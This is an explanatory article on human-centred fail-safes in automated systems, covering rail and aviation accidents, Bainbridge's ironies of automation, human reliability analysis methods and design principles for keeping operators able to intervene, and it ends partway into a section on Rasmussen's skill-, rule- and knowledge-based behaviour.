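# Human-centred fail-safes for complex automated systems

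## What a human-centred fail-safe is

A fail-safe is a feature that brings a system to a safe condition when something in it fails. Most fail-safes are mechanical or electrical and work without anyone's help. A human-centred fail-safe depends on a person to notice, understand and correct a failure, and on designers to make that possible. Airlines, power stations, chemical plants, hospitals and carmakers all use them, especially for failures that nobody planned for. The subject belongs to human factors, the field of engineering and psychology that studies how people work with machines. In this field, "operator" usually means the person responsible for a system while it runs, such as a pilot, a driver, a control-room worker or a reviewer of an AI system's output.

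### A brake that needs no judgement

The air brake on a train is a fail-safe that doesn't need a person to act. Compressors on the locomotive fill a pipe along the whole train with air at about 90 pounds per square inch, and every car carries its own reservoir of compressed air. The brakes stay off while the pipe is full. When the pressure in the pipe drops far enough, a valve on each car lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder, which pushes the brake shoes against the wheels. Drivers slow a train by letting air out of the pipe. If a coupling separates and tears the hose, the air escapes and the cars brake.

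This works because the designers knew in advance what would break, and because a stopped train is nearly always safer than a runaway one. But a slightly different failure, such as a slow loss of air instead of a sudden one, can remove the protection. On the night of 5 July 2013 an engineer left an oil train on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with these automatic brakes released. Seven hand brakes and a separate set of locomotive brakes, which grip only while air pressure lasts, held the train. Firefighters putting out a fire on the lead locomotive shut down its engine. That left no compressor running, and the brake pipe lost about 1 psi a minute. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reports that when investigators later reproduced the leak on a similar train, the pressure fell too slowly to set off the automatic brakes. At Lac-Mégantic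 the locomotive brakes weakened as their air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

### When stopping is not safe

Many systems cannot be made safe just by stopping them. The crew of a damaged airliner must keep flying until they can land. In many nuclear reactors, the control rods drop under gravity when the power fails and end the chain reaction in seconds. This is a fail-safe like the train brake, but the radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat, roughly 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown, and the core needs cooling long afterwards. A car on a motorway can stop, but it is a hazard if it stops in a live lane, and pulling over requires a shoulder and a gap in the traffic.

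Engineers have several words for what a system does after a fault, and they use them loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, tried to tidy them up. They start from the safe state, a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults f they then assign a value o(f):

- o(f) = 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still does its job;
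- o(f) = 0 if it stays in a safe state but stops doing its job;
- o(f) = −1 if it cannot stay in a safe state.

A system with the value 0 is fail-safe in the strict sense if the condition it moves to is well defined. A system with the value 1 is fail-operational if it performs at least as well as the design requires of a fault-free system, and fail-degraded if it performs worse. The "limp home" mode of a car engine, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed, is fail-degraded. A system with the value −1 is fail-unsafe.

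How a part is labelled can depend on the system around it. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car whose steering has no mechanical link to the steering wheel and relies on two electric motors. The first motor is fail-safe because it goes limp when it has a fault. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the second motor can supply all the force the design requires, and fail-degraded if it supplies less but enough to drive safely. Without the second motor, the same limp motor would leave the car with no steering. For similar reasons, Stolte and colleagues distinguish a safe state from the "minimal risk condition" in industry standards, which an automated car reaches when it cannot finish a trip. A car in that condition may still pose an unacceptable risk.

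Handing control to a person differs from stopping or continuing with reduced function because it leaves the hazard in place and requires someone else to find a safe state, often with little time. Stolte and colleagues note that designers of highly automated cars cannot count on a driver as a fallback, so these cars need to be able to reach a safe state on their own.

A handover is not human-centred just because a human takes over. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 safety projects and found that many treated a technology as human-centred simply because it affected people. One project trained a neural network to predict how drivers would respond when they had to take back control, and described the result as a human-centred framework. The reviewers disagreed because the project had looked at the driver and the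 algorithm but left out the wider setting in which people work, including tasks, staffing, workload, training and other equipment. Only one of the 22, on AI in ambulance dispatch, had used a method for studying that setting. This standard is demanding, but fail-safes need some version of it, because a stop button is a poor safeguard if the operator has no way to tell when to press it.

### Foreseen and unforeseen failures

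A failure is foreseen if the designers wrote an automatic response or a procedure for it, and unforeseen otherwise. A foreseen failure can still surprise the operator. For example, a pilot may encounter a fault for the first time even though the manual has covered it for decades.

The leak at Lac-Mégantic was foreseen in this sense. The railway instructed crews never to depend on air brakes to hold a standing train. It set a minimum of nine hand brakes for a train of that length and required a test of them with all the air brakes off. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the engineer applied seven and ran the test with the locomotive brakes still on. So a person was the safeguard that night, but the job was to carry out a known procedure rather than work out a new one.

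Testing can reduce the number of unforeseen failures but cannot list the ones that remain, partly because faults can combine in so many ways. A machine with 100 possible faults has 4,950 different pairs of them and about 10^30 combinations in all, so engineers commonly assume that only one fault will occur at a time. Stolte and colleagues point out that a system loses a label such as "fail-safe" if even one combination is not covered, and that knowing every combination is "challenging to say the least".

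Even that count begins from a list of known faults, but some failures involve no fault. For example, a camera and its software can work exactly as specified and still fail in a scene the specification left out. Before anyone can test for a situation, someone has to describe it, or at least a way of generating it. Random trials and long road tests do reveal surprises, and each one counts as foreseen once engineers have written a response to it. Passing many tests can make further surprises less likely, but it doesn't show what the remaining ones are.

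### The roles a person can play

"The operator will deal with it" can mean quite different jobs.

| Role | Example | What it demands of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Active controller | An air traffic controller directing aircraft by radio | Continuous attention, and skill that stays fresh through use |
| Monitor | A chemical-plant operator watching a process that runs itself | Spotting a rare fault after hours in which nothing happened |
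| Approver of proposed actions | A doctor accepting or rejecting a dose that software proposes | Independent grounds for judging the proposal, and time to use them |
| Standby for takeover | A driver who must resume steering when the car sounds an alert | Grasping the traffic situation within seconds |
| Remote helper | A worker in an operations centre guiding a driverless car past roadworks | Understanding a distant place through cameras and a delayed data link |
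| Restorer after a shutdown | An engineer restarting a power grid after a blackout | Finding out why the system stopped before starting it again |

A monitor has to detect failures unaided, whereas a standby operator can in principle wait for an alert. But an unforeseen failure may not trigger an alert, so anyone who relies on a standby driver to handle such failures is also relying on that driver to monitor the system.

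In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly warn against treating the operator as the answer to every hazard. They argue that if a person serves as a safety function, somebody has to show that the person will perform it reliably, a step that discussions of autonomous machines often skip. They describe a "control-room problem" in nuclear and chemical plants, where operators struggle to stay vigilant through quiet periods, then have to act suddenly without the understanding or practice they need. Later researchers call the underlying loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly think pilots and air traffic controllers avoid the control-room problem because their work is highly interactive. That seems right for controllers and for a pilot flying by hand, but it is less convincing for a pilot who spends most of a long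 flight watching an autopilot.

Alexander and colleagues expect operators under pressure to step outside their written duties. This complicates safety analysis, but it is also much of the reason for having a person there. They think designers neglect the work of recovery in particular, and cite a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a crashed drone. The dangerous part of an incident may begin after an automatic shutdown, when someone has to retrieve the machine.

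### Supervisory control and situation awareness

Monitoring, approving and standing by are all forms of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automation, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of controlling the process directly. The idea developed through work on remote manipulators. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers might share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

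An experimental arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the same period illustrates the work. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator placed the arm on the nut and entered a short program that told it to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread and the program repeated the turn. The operator could interrupt at any time by pulling on a control stick whose movements the arm normally copied. Because the arm had moved during the program and the stick had not, the two had to be realigned before manual control could resume. People who take over from automation face a similar mismatch between their understanding of the system and its actual state.

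Operators have to recover situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. The human factors engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. For an operator in charge of a storage tank, perception is seeing that the liquid is falling, comprehension is realising that the cause is a leaking valve and not higher demand, and projection is knowing that the pump will run dry in ten minutes. A bigger gauge helps with perception but may not help with comprehension or projection. Unforeseen failures are hard mostly at the level of comprehension, because the readings can all be visible and still fit no pattern the operator has learned.

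### Levels and stages of automation

How much there is to recover depends partly on how much the machine was doing. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels, which later writers have reworded. In condensed form it runs:

1. The person does everything unaided.
2. The computer lists the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
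6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then reports what it did.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and reports only if its program calls for a report.
10. It acts without involving the person at all.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for a fail-safe. If the person is distracted, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. Which default is safer depends on whether doing nothing is safe.

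The scale mainly ranks authority over decisions and actions, so it is of little use for describing a machine that only gathers or interprets data. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later stages and gains authority at each, and laboratory experiments have examined how this affects people when the automation fails. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, so designers should judge a proposal first by its effects on workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss, and then by criteria such as reliability.

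Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control-room operators, agree with the human factors researcher David Kaber that models like this one may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often don't match what happens there. The stages are still a convenient way to describe what a machine does, but using them to predict what people working with it will do is harder and more doubtful.

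The scheme describes a hospital example well. One project that Preston and colleagues reviewed concerned AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. Suppose a hospital combines such advice with a bedside monitor, a diagnostic program and an infusion pump. The monitor sounds an alert when blood pressure falls below a limit. This is information acquisition, because the device picks out a reading but staff must interpret it. The diagnostic program performs analysis by combining many readings into a probable diagnosis of sepsis. Software that only recommends a drug and a dose performs action selection at level 4. The infusion pump carries out the action by delivering the drug, at level 5 if a nurse must first confirm the rate and at level 7 or above if the pump adjusts the rate by itself.

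Staff have to catch a different failure at each stage. If the alert doesn't sound, a nurse has to notice without prompting that the patient looks worse. A wrong diagnosis is easier to catch if the doctor can still see the readings behind it, and wrong advice is easier to catch if the doctor has already thought about the alternatives. When the pump is at fault, the drug is already entering the patient. Switching the pump off may not be safe either, because patients in septic shock often depend on a continuous infusion to maintain their blood pressure, which can collapse within minutes if the infusion stops.

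## Why a standby operator is weakest when most needed

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), explained why the control-room problem is so hard to design away. Her paper is five pages long, deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industries, and takes most of its evidence from other people's studies. The argument has five steps:

1. Designers regard operators as unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as they can.
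2. Operators keep the tasks "which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice they watch the automation and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires practised hands, a working knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
4. People get all of these from controlling the process, which the automation now does.
5. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, so it demands more skill than ordinary running.

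Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves operators with a job that only someone already controlling the process could do. The fourth step is the most open to doubt, because it depends on how often operators have to intervene. Operators who deal with alarms all day keep learning about the plant. Bainbridge accepts this, and so calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely requires intervention, may require the most spending on training.

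A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, but then asks an operator to check those decisions. If the computer is faster and takes more into account, nobody can follow its reasoning as it happens, so the operator monitoring it can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

### How operators fall out of the loop

The phrase "out of the loop" comes from control engineering. A controller compares the actual state of a process with the desired state, makes a correction and compares again. A person steering by hand is part of that loop. An autopilot takes the person out of it, which affects them in several ways.

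The operator's attention drifts first. Bainbridge, citing research by the psychologist N. H. Mackworth, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. She calls monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", which is an overstatement. Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, missed more of them after the first half hour but still caught most. But the jumps came every few minutes, while a serious plant fault may come once in several years.

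An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants make operators log readings at intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without taking them in. Looking away can be reasonable, since a busy operator gains little from checking a machine that has always been right. Researchers have used laboratory experiments on complacency to test how far people cut back on such checks.

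People who do keep watching may still understand the process less well than if they were controlling it. An operator running a process by hand is always predicting what it will do next and deciding how to respond. These predictions take time to build up, and they are more useful in an emergency than a memory of the readings. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A standby operator who must act at once doesn't have that time and has to decide with very little information. Bainbridge also speculates that a display may be too easy to read, because people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means.

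Automation can also hide a fault. A controller that holds a temperature or heading steady compensates for a developing fault as it would for any small disturbance. The reading that would have revealed the trend stays flat until the controller can no longer compensate, and by then the operator may have little time left. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Skills fade without use. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas beginners overshoot and swing around the target. Fine judgement of when and how much to correct is especially easy to lose, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. This also makes diagnosis harder, because if a reading swings after a correction, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction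 was clumsy.

Diagnostic knowledge also declines, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice would help much. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Researchers have since measured some of these losses among working pilots.

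Written procedures do not make up for a standby operator's weakness, because they cannot cover every case and someone has to notice when they don't fit. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the whole field. Human factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to limit variation in how people work, yet few of these measures would succeed if people never varied what they did.

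Surprise makes this worse. After thousands of uneventful hours, an operator expects the automation to be right and may at first blame a strange reading on a bad sensor. Bainbridge cites research that found people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling even when they choose when to switch, which operators can rarely do in a failure. They then have to refocus, work out what the process is doing and regain their feel for the controls, all at once.

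### Norman's objection

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman agreed that these problems occur, but he blamed poor feedback rather than the usual explanation, too much automation. He thought crews could cope with a great deal of automation if it kept them informed.

One of his cases, which involved no automation, shows that a silent colleague can leave someone out of the loop much as an autopilot can. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, after the captain became incapacitated and the first officer didn't realise. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. He often flew low and hardly ever answered callouts, so his silence seemed normal. In an earlier simulator study at United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft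 hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

Norman's other two cases do involve autopilots. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in an outer engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In the other case, which a crew reported in 1987, a three-engined airliner was leaking fuel from one wing at 35,000 feet. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by steadily turning the control wheel to the right, which nobody noticed at first. The second officer saw that one tank was losing fuel when all the engines were drawing from another, and said so before he understood why. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, then noticed that the wheel was turned.

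Norman suggests that if the first officer had been flying by hand, he or she would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the crew would have looked for the cause much earlier. The autopilot gave no such warning. Norman attributes this to designers, who consider the job finished once the machine works and treat feedback as secondary.

Norman's cases only partly support him. The information was in the cockpit both times, because the autopilot moves the same wheel the pilots use. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, and the second officer again missed the turning wheel, despite having read the original report. Norman concluded that a turning wheel is too faint a cue, but the result fits Bainbridge's account of attention just as well. In the 747, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the crew knew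 about the engine, and the captain was so absorbed in it that he failed to monitor his flight instruments properly.

Better feedback gives a crew more time but no practice. If poor feedback is the whole problem, well-informed operators should take over from heavy automation about as well as from light automation. But if Bainbridge is right about skill and knowledge, they should still do worse with heavy automation, however good the display.

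Norman also acknowledged that good feedback is hard to provide. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report unusual corrections or a fuel leak, he wrote, but the next fault would involve a different system, and nobody knew how to solve the general problem. The usual substitute was a separate alarm on each instrument, but the large number of unreliable alarms created further problems. He concluded that automation should become either less intelligent or more so, because it could take over people's work but could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed. In a later essay about self-driving cars, Norman wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent. This explanation emphasises attention more than feedback, which brings his view closer to Bainbridge's.

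### Too much reliance and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite errors in how people rely on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which includes automation complacency and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on people, a problem close to the one Bainbridge complained about.

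*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates overreliance with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Its example of too little trust is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm checks a machine a million times, and a fault is present in 100 of those checks. If the alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds wrongly in 1 per cent of the healthy checks, it will sound 99 times for real faults and 9,999 times falsely, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. Operators who ignore the alarm will nearly always be right, so they may also ignore it when the fault is real.

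Switching automation off can be useful, because it gives operators practice they would need if the automation failed. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She saw this as a sign of how much people value their skill.

### When more reliable automation makes things worse

The ironies of automation matter for safety only if operators get worse at catching failures faster than the automation becomes more reliable. If the automation fails at a rate f and the operator catches a share c of the failures, the rate of uncaught failures is f(1 − c). The numbers in the table are invented.

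| Automation fails once in | Share the operator catches | Uncaught failures per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 hours | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 hours | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 hours | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second row the automation is five times as reliable as in the first, but the system as a whole is 20 per cent worse. To find the break-even point, set the new rate of uncaught failures equal to the old one:

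(1/5,000)(1 − c) = 1/10,000, so c = 0.5.

More generally, if failures become r times rarer, the share that the operator misses can grow by a factor of r before the system gets worse. Here r is 5 and the operator originally missed a tenth of failures, so the share missed can grow to half.

A lower catch rate does not prove that the operator has got worse. In the first row, ten failures occur in 10,000 hours, and the operator catches nine. Suppose engineers then eliminate eight easy failures that the operator would have caught. The operator catches one of the remaining two and misses the other, as before. The catch rate has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, the break-even point, although the operator is as capable as ever. In this example, only the further fall to 0.4 would reflect a loss of skill or attention.

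The irony does not apply if the machine improves enough. With these numbers, once failures are more than ten times rarer, the system is safer than before even if the operator catches none of them. Smaller improvements are enough if the operator was never good at catching failures. If the operator caught only half of them, failures need only become more than twice as rare. The irony also matters less if the system can shut itself down safely when it fails, or if operators get enough practice to stay sharp.

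In real systems c is much harder to measure than f. A machine that fails once in 5,000 hours produces about ten failures in 50,000 hours. That is too few to tell a catch rate of 0.4 from one of 0.5, so a company could make its system slightly worse and not find out for years.

### The time budget

An operator can catch a failure in time only if there is enough time to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. Suppose the pump on the storage tank with the leaking valve will run dry ten minutes after the leak starts. An operator who has been controlling the tank all morning might need one minute to notice the problem, three to trace the leak to a valve, one to decide what to do and two to close the valve, for a total of seven. A standby operator might need two, six, one and three minutes for the same steps, for a total of twelve, and would be two minutes late. If the first sign of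 trouble comes four minutes after the leak starts, only six minutes remain and both operators are too late.

Bainbridge decided which failures to leave to people by how quickly they develop. If a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. A person can handle failures that leave several minutes to think. For those in between, operators can gain time to think by using responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. This works only if the designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category, so it offers little protection against unforeseen failures.

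### From a time budget to an error probability

Human reliability analysis estimates how likely people are to fail at a given task, usually as part of a wider study of a plant's risks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, develops such methods for nuclear power. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, combines the probability of making a mistake with the probability of running out of time:

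P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pc is the probability that people get the task wrong even though they have enough time. To estimate it, analysts consider how people might fail to detect the problem, understand it, decide, act or coordinate with other teams. They start with base error rates that depend on how familiar the situation is, how good the information is and how complex the task is. They then adjust these rates for conditions such as fatigue and poor displays. Pt is the probability that people working at a normal pace need more time than they have. If Pc is 0.01 and Pt is 0.003, the overall probability of failure is about 0.013.

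Neither time is a single number. Most crews finish a task in roughly the same time, but a few take far longer, and the time available varies with the state of the plant. Analysts therefore describe each time with a probability distribution, and the choice of distribution matters a great deal. In an NRC example, half of crews finish within 20 minutes and 95 per cent within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95 per cent chance of being 35 or less. The NRC kept those figures fixed and changed only the assumed shape of the distribution for the time available:

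| Assumed time available | Crews running out of time, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Exactly 30 minutes | 1.3 |
| Lognormal distribution | 29 |
| Gamma distribution | 29 |
| Normal distribution | 59 |
| Weibull distribution | 250 |

The highest estimate is about 190 times the lowest. The lowest assumes a fixed time, which the NRC warns gives too low an answer, but the other estimates still differ almost ninefold. They differ because of the rare cases where the crew has unusually little time. There is a one in 20 chance that the crew has less than about 23 minutes under the Weibull distribution, or less than about 26 minutes under the lognormal.

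The spread in how long crews take matters even more. For analysts with only a single estimate of that time, the NRC offers a standard spread, based on data from control-room crews, that is much wider than the one in its example. Using that spread in the lognormal case raises the result from 29 to roughly 850 per 10,000. The NRC adds that even this spread may be too optimistic for work outside the control room.

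An older and simpler NRC method called SPAR-H starts with an error probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. Analysts multiply these by factors for available time, stress, training and five other conditions. For diagnosis, having more than 30 minutes can count as "extra time" and cut the error probability to a tenth, so a small change in the time estimate can have a large effect. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (2011), caution analysts against overly precise time estimates for this reason. Another weakness is that the method's source documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from, according to *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*.

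Another widely used method, THERP, dates from 1983 and includes a curve for estimating the chance that people fail to diagnose a fault in the time available. In slides from 2020, the engineering consultancy Jensen Hughes called the curve "wildly speculative" and noted that THERP's documentation acknowledges this, but found that the method works well for estimating errors in carrying out many nuclear plant tasks.

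The NRC has also asked experts how to estimate these times. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop with four NRC specialists and two from industry. Two more industry experts contributed by email. The group discussed good practice and limitations but did not produce new numbers.

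These methods are more useful for comparing two designs or finding the step that takes too long than for stating how often people will fail. Like tests, they cover only failures that someone has already described. An analyst can rate a scenario as unfamiliar to the crew, but cannot calculate an error probability for a scenario nobody has thought of.

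## Design principles for keeping human judgement usable

Designers cannot write a procedure for a failure nobody has thought of, but they can influence what the operator knows when it happens, what the operator has been doing until then and how much time remains. Much of the advice on how to do this comes from aviation. MITRE's *Lessons Lost Automation in Aviation Guidelines* (2021) recounts that in 1976 the researcher Edwards listed six problems with the design of aircraft automation, including the lack of a clear philosophy of how people and machines should work together. Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) proposed some early guidelines, and NASA's Charles Billings later built a fuller philosophy on them.

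### Billings's human-centred automation

Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, starts from aviation law, which makes the pilot in command responsible for the safety of a flight. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A pilot who is responsible must be in command, and that requires an active role in the flight.
2. To play an active role, the pilot needs information about the flight, including what the automation is doing.
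3. Automation can fail, so the pilot must be able to monitor it.
4. Pilots detect a failure by comparing what the automation does with what it normally does, so its normal behaviour must be predictable.
5. Pilots fail too, so the automation should monitor them.
6. Monitoring in either direction requires information about what the other party is trying to do.

The fifth step is hard to carry out because a computer cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who has failed to act.

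Billings based these principles on accident and incident reports and on 35 years of work with pilots, and he called many of them arguable. He acknowledged that US airline accident rates had stayed level or fallen during the ten years that highly automated two-pilot aircraft had been in service. He was concerned with a smaller group of accidents in which crews and automation had worked badly together.

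### Keeping the person involved in choosing actions

Operators who only watch lose track of the process, so Billings wanted pilots to have meaningful tasks throughout a flight. One way to do this is "management by consent", in which the automation waits for approval, instead of "management by exception", in which it acts unless the pilot objects. Consent keeps the pilot involved in decisions, but a pilot who has approved 500 sensible proposals may barely read the next one. Billings admitted that nobody yet knew how to stop consent from becoming perfunctory.

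Requiring operators to do more than approve what a system proposes may help keep their judgement usable. For example, flight computers look up the correct landing speeds in a stored table. Billings suggested that designers could require pilots to enter these speeds themselves, or at least verify them. Verifying is quicker, but he thought it might be less effective. That seems likely, since a pilot has to work out or find a number to enter it but can verify one at a glance.

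### Showing what the automation is doing

Norman blamed silent automation for many of these problems, and later writers have tried to specify what it should report. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, lists seven things a flight crew should be able to tell from the interface:

- what state the automation is in;
- what its current targets are;
- what limits its ability to reach them;
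- whether it is approaching the edge of its operating range;
- whether its data are valid;
- whether what it is doing makes sense in the wider situation;
- how to intervene.

Operators most need to know that automation is approaching its limit when it is compensating for a hidden fault, as in Norman's case of the leaking fuel tank. The usual solution is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, point out that such alarms tend to sound too early or too late. Suppose an autopilot sounds an alarm when it has used 80 per cent of its available control. The crew has 20 minutes before the autopilot reaches its limit if demand grows by one percentage point a minute, but only one minute if it grows by 20 points a minute. A gauge showing both the amount of control in use and how fast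 it is rising would let the crew tell these cases apart well before the alarm.

Billings added that automation should never fail silently. He was especially worried about controllers that stop working, because a stable aircraft may carry on and the crew may not notice that nobody is flying it. But crews also come to depend on warnings. Airlines had installed altitude alerts to back up the crews' own checks, and after years of reliable service crews were using the alerts as their main check. "Assume that pilots will rely on reliable automation, because they will", he wrote. Billings also thought too much information could be at least as dangerous as too little.

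### Making automation predictable and easy to redirect

Operators should be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, call these requirements observability and directability. Without directability, an operator who disagrees with one action may have to switch the whole system off and take on all its work at once.

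Klein and colleagues suggest that people could direct automation through policies, which are explicit limits on what it may do. An operator can tighten or relax a policy while the system is running, without changing its code. They also note that the most adaptable machines may be the least predictable. If a system keeps adjusting to an operator's habits, the operator has no stable behaviour to learn.

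*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes coactive design, an approach centred on interdependence. Designers assign each task to the person or the machine, then work out what each needs from the other to do it. For example, a driverless car may be able to steer past roadworks but be unable to determine whether a row of cones closes the lane. A remote helper needs to see which cones the car has detected and its planned path, and to be able to correct that path without driving the car. Designers of AI agents have since taken up similar ideas.

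Exchanging all this information takes effort, which Klein and colleagues call the cost of coordination. They think the machine should do as much of this work as possible, because an operator who spends the day responding to its prompts has less attention left for the process.

### Changing who does what

Adaptive automation changes how work is divided between operator and machine while the system is running. NASA described it in a technical memorandum as a new area of automation design. Typically, the machine takes over a task when the operator is overloaded and returns it when the workload is low. The trigger might be an event such as an engine failure, a drop in the operator's performance or a physical sign such as heart rate. The aim is to prevent overload without leaving the operator idle for so long that attention and skill fade. Experimenters have tested a simple version that briefly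 returns a task to manual control.

When the system decides how to divide the work, the division may change when the operator is busiest and least able to keep track of it. Delegation avoids this by letting the operator decide. A pilot might tell the automation to hold an altitude for the next ten minutes, or to plan and fly the whole descent. The pilot then knows who is doing what, but may be too busy to give the instructions.

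The University of Illinois project *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* reverses the usual roles, so that the pilot flies while the automation monitors and intervenes when needed. This keeps the pilot in practice and removes the need to take over suddenly. But the automation can intervene only when it detects a danger its designers specified, so it protects against pilots' mistakes better than against unforeseen failures. The pilot must still handle those failures, but is already flying when they occur.

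### Sharing control and handing it back gradually

In shared control, the person and the machine act on the same control at the same time. A car may nudge the steering wheel to stay near the centre of the lane while the driver steers, and the driver can feel the nudge and push against it. *Application of the H-Mode* extends a version of this idea from cars to aircraft. The H stands for horse. A rider can keep the reins tight or let them go slack while the horse finds its own way, and can feel what the horse is doing either way.

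Shared control is meant to preserve the operator's feel for the process and to reveal when the automation is compensating for a problem. With their hands on the wheel, the pilots in the fuel-leak case might have felt the autopilot pulling harder and harder to one side. But when the person and the machine push in opposite directions, the person may not know which is overriding the other. A driver can also relax and let the machine do nearly all the steering.

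A sudden handback gives the operator no chance to regain that feel. Klein and colleagues describe a "bumpy transfer of control" in which automation compensates invisibly for ice on a wing until it reaches its limit, then hands over to an unprepared crew. Engineers can remove the mechanical bump by matching the manual controls to the automation's last output, but preparing the operator takes longer. In a gradual handback, the automation would warn the operator early and give the reason, let them take hold of the controls while it was still working, and only then disengage.

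Handing control back gradually works for trouble that builds slowly, such as icing, but not for a computer that fails without warning. It also blurs responsibility. Billings insisted that automation must never allow a situation in which no one is in charge, so the system needs to show unmistakably who is responsible at each stage.

### Reversible actions and extra time

Operators facing an unfamiliar fault often guess wrong at first. Rasmussen and Vicente, in *Coping with human errors through system design*, argue that many errors come from the same processes by which people learn and adapt, so training and better displays cannot remove them all. They therefore want designers to help people recover from errors. One way is to make actions reversible. An operator who can close a valve, watch what happens and open it again can test an explanation safely, which isn't possible with actions that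 can't be undone, such as draining the tank or injecting a drug.

Extra time helps for the same reason. In the earlier example, the standby operator needed twelve minutes and the pump ran dry after ten. If the liquid escapes at a steady rate, a tank with a fifth more liquid above the pump inlet would give the operator just enough time. But storing more of a toxic or flammable liquid also makes a bad leak worse, so chemical engineers often have good reason to keep tanks small.

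### Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour

Even with enough time and automation that works properly, the operator still has to understand what has gone wrong in the plant. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained why this is much harder when the fault is unfamiliar. He distinguished three ways people control their actions and showed how an operator could use the same flowmeter in all three.

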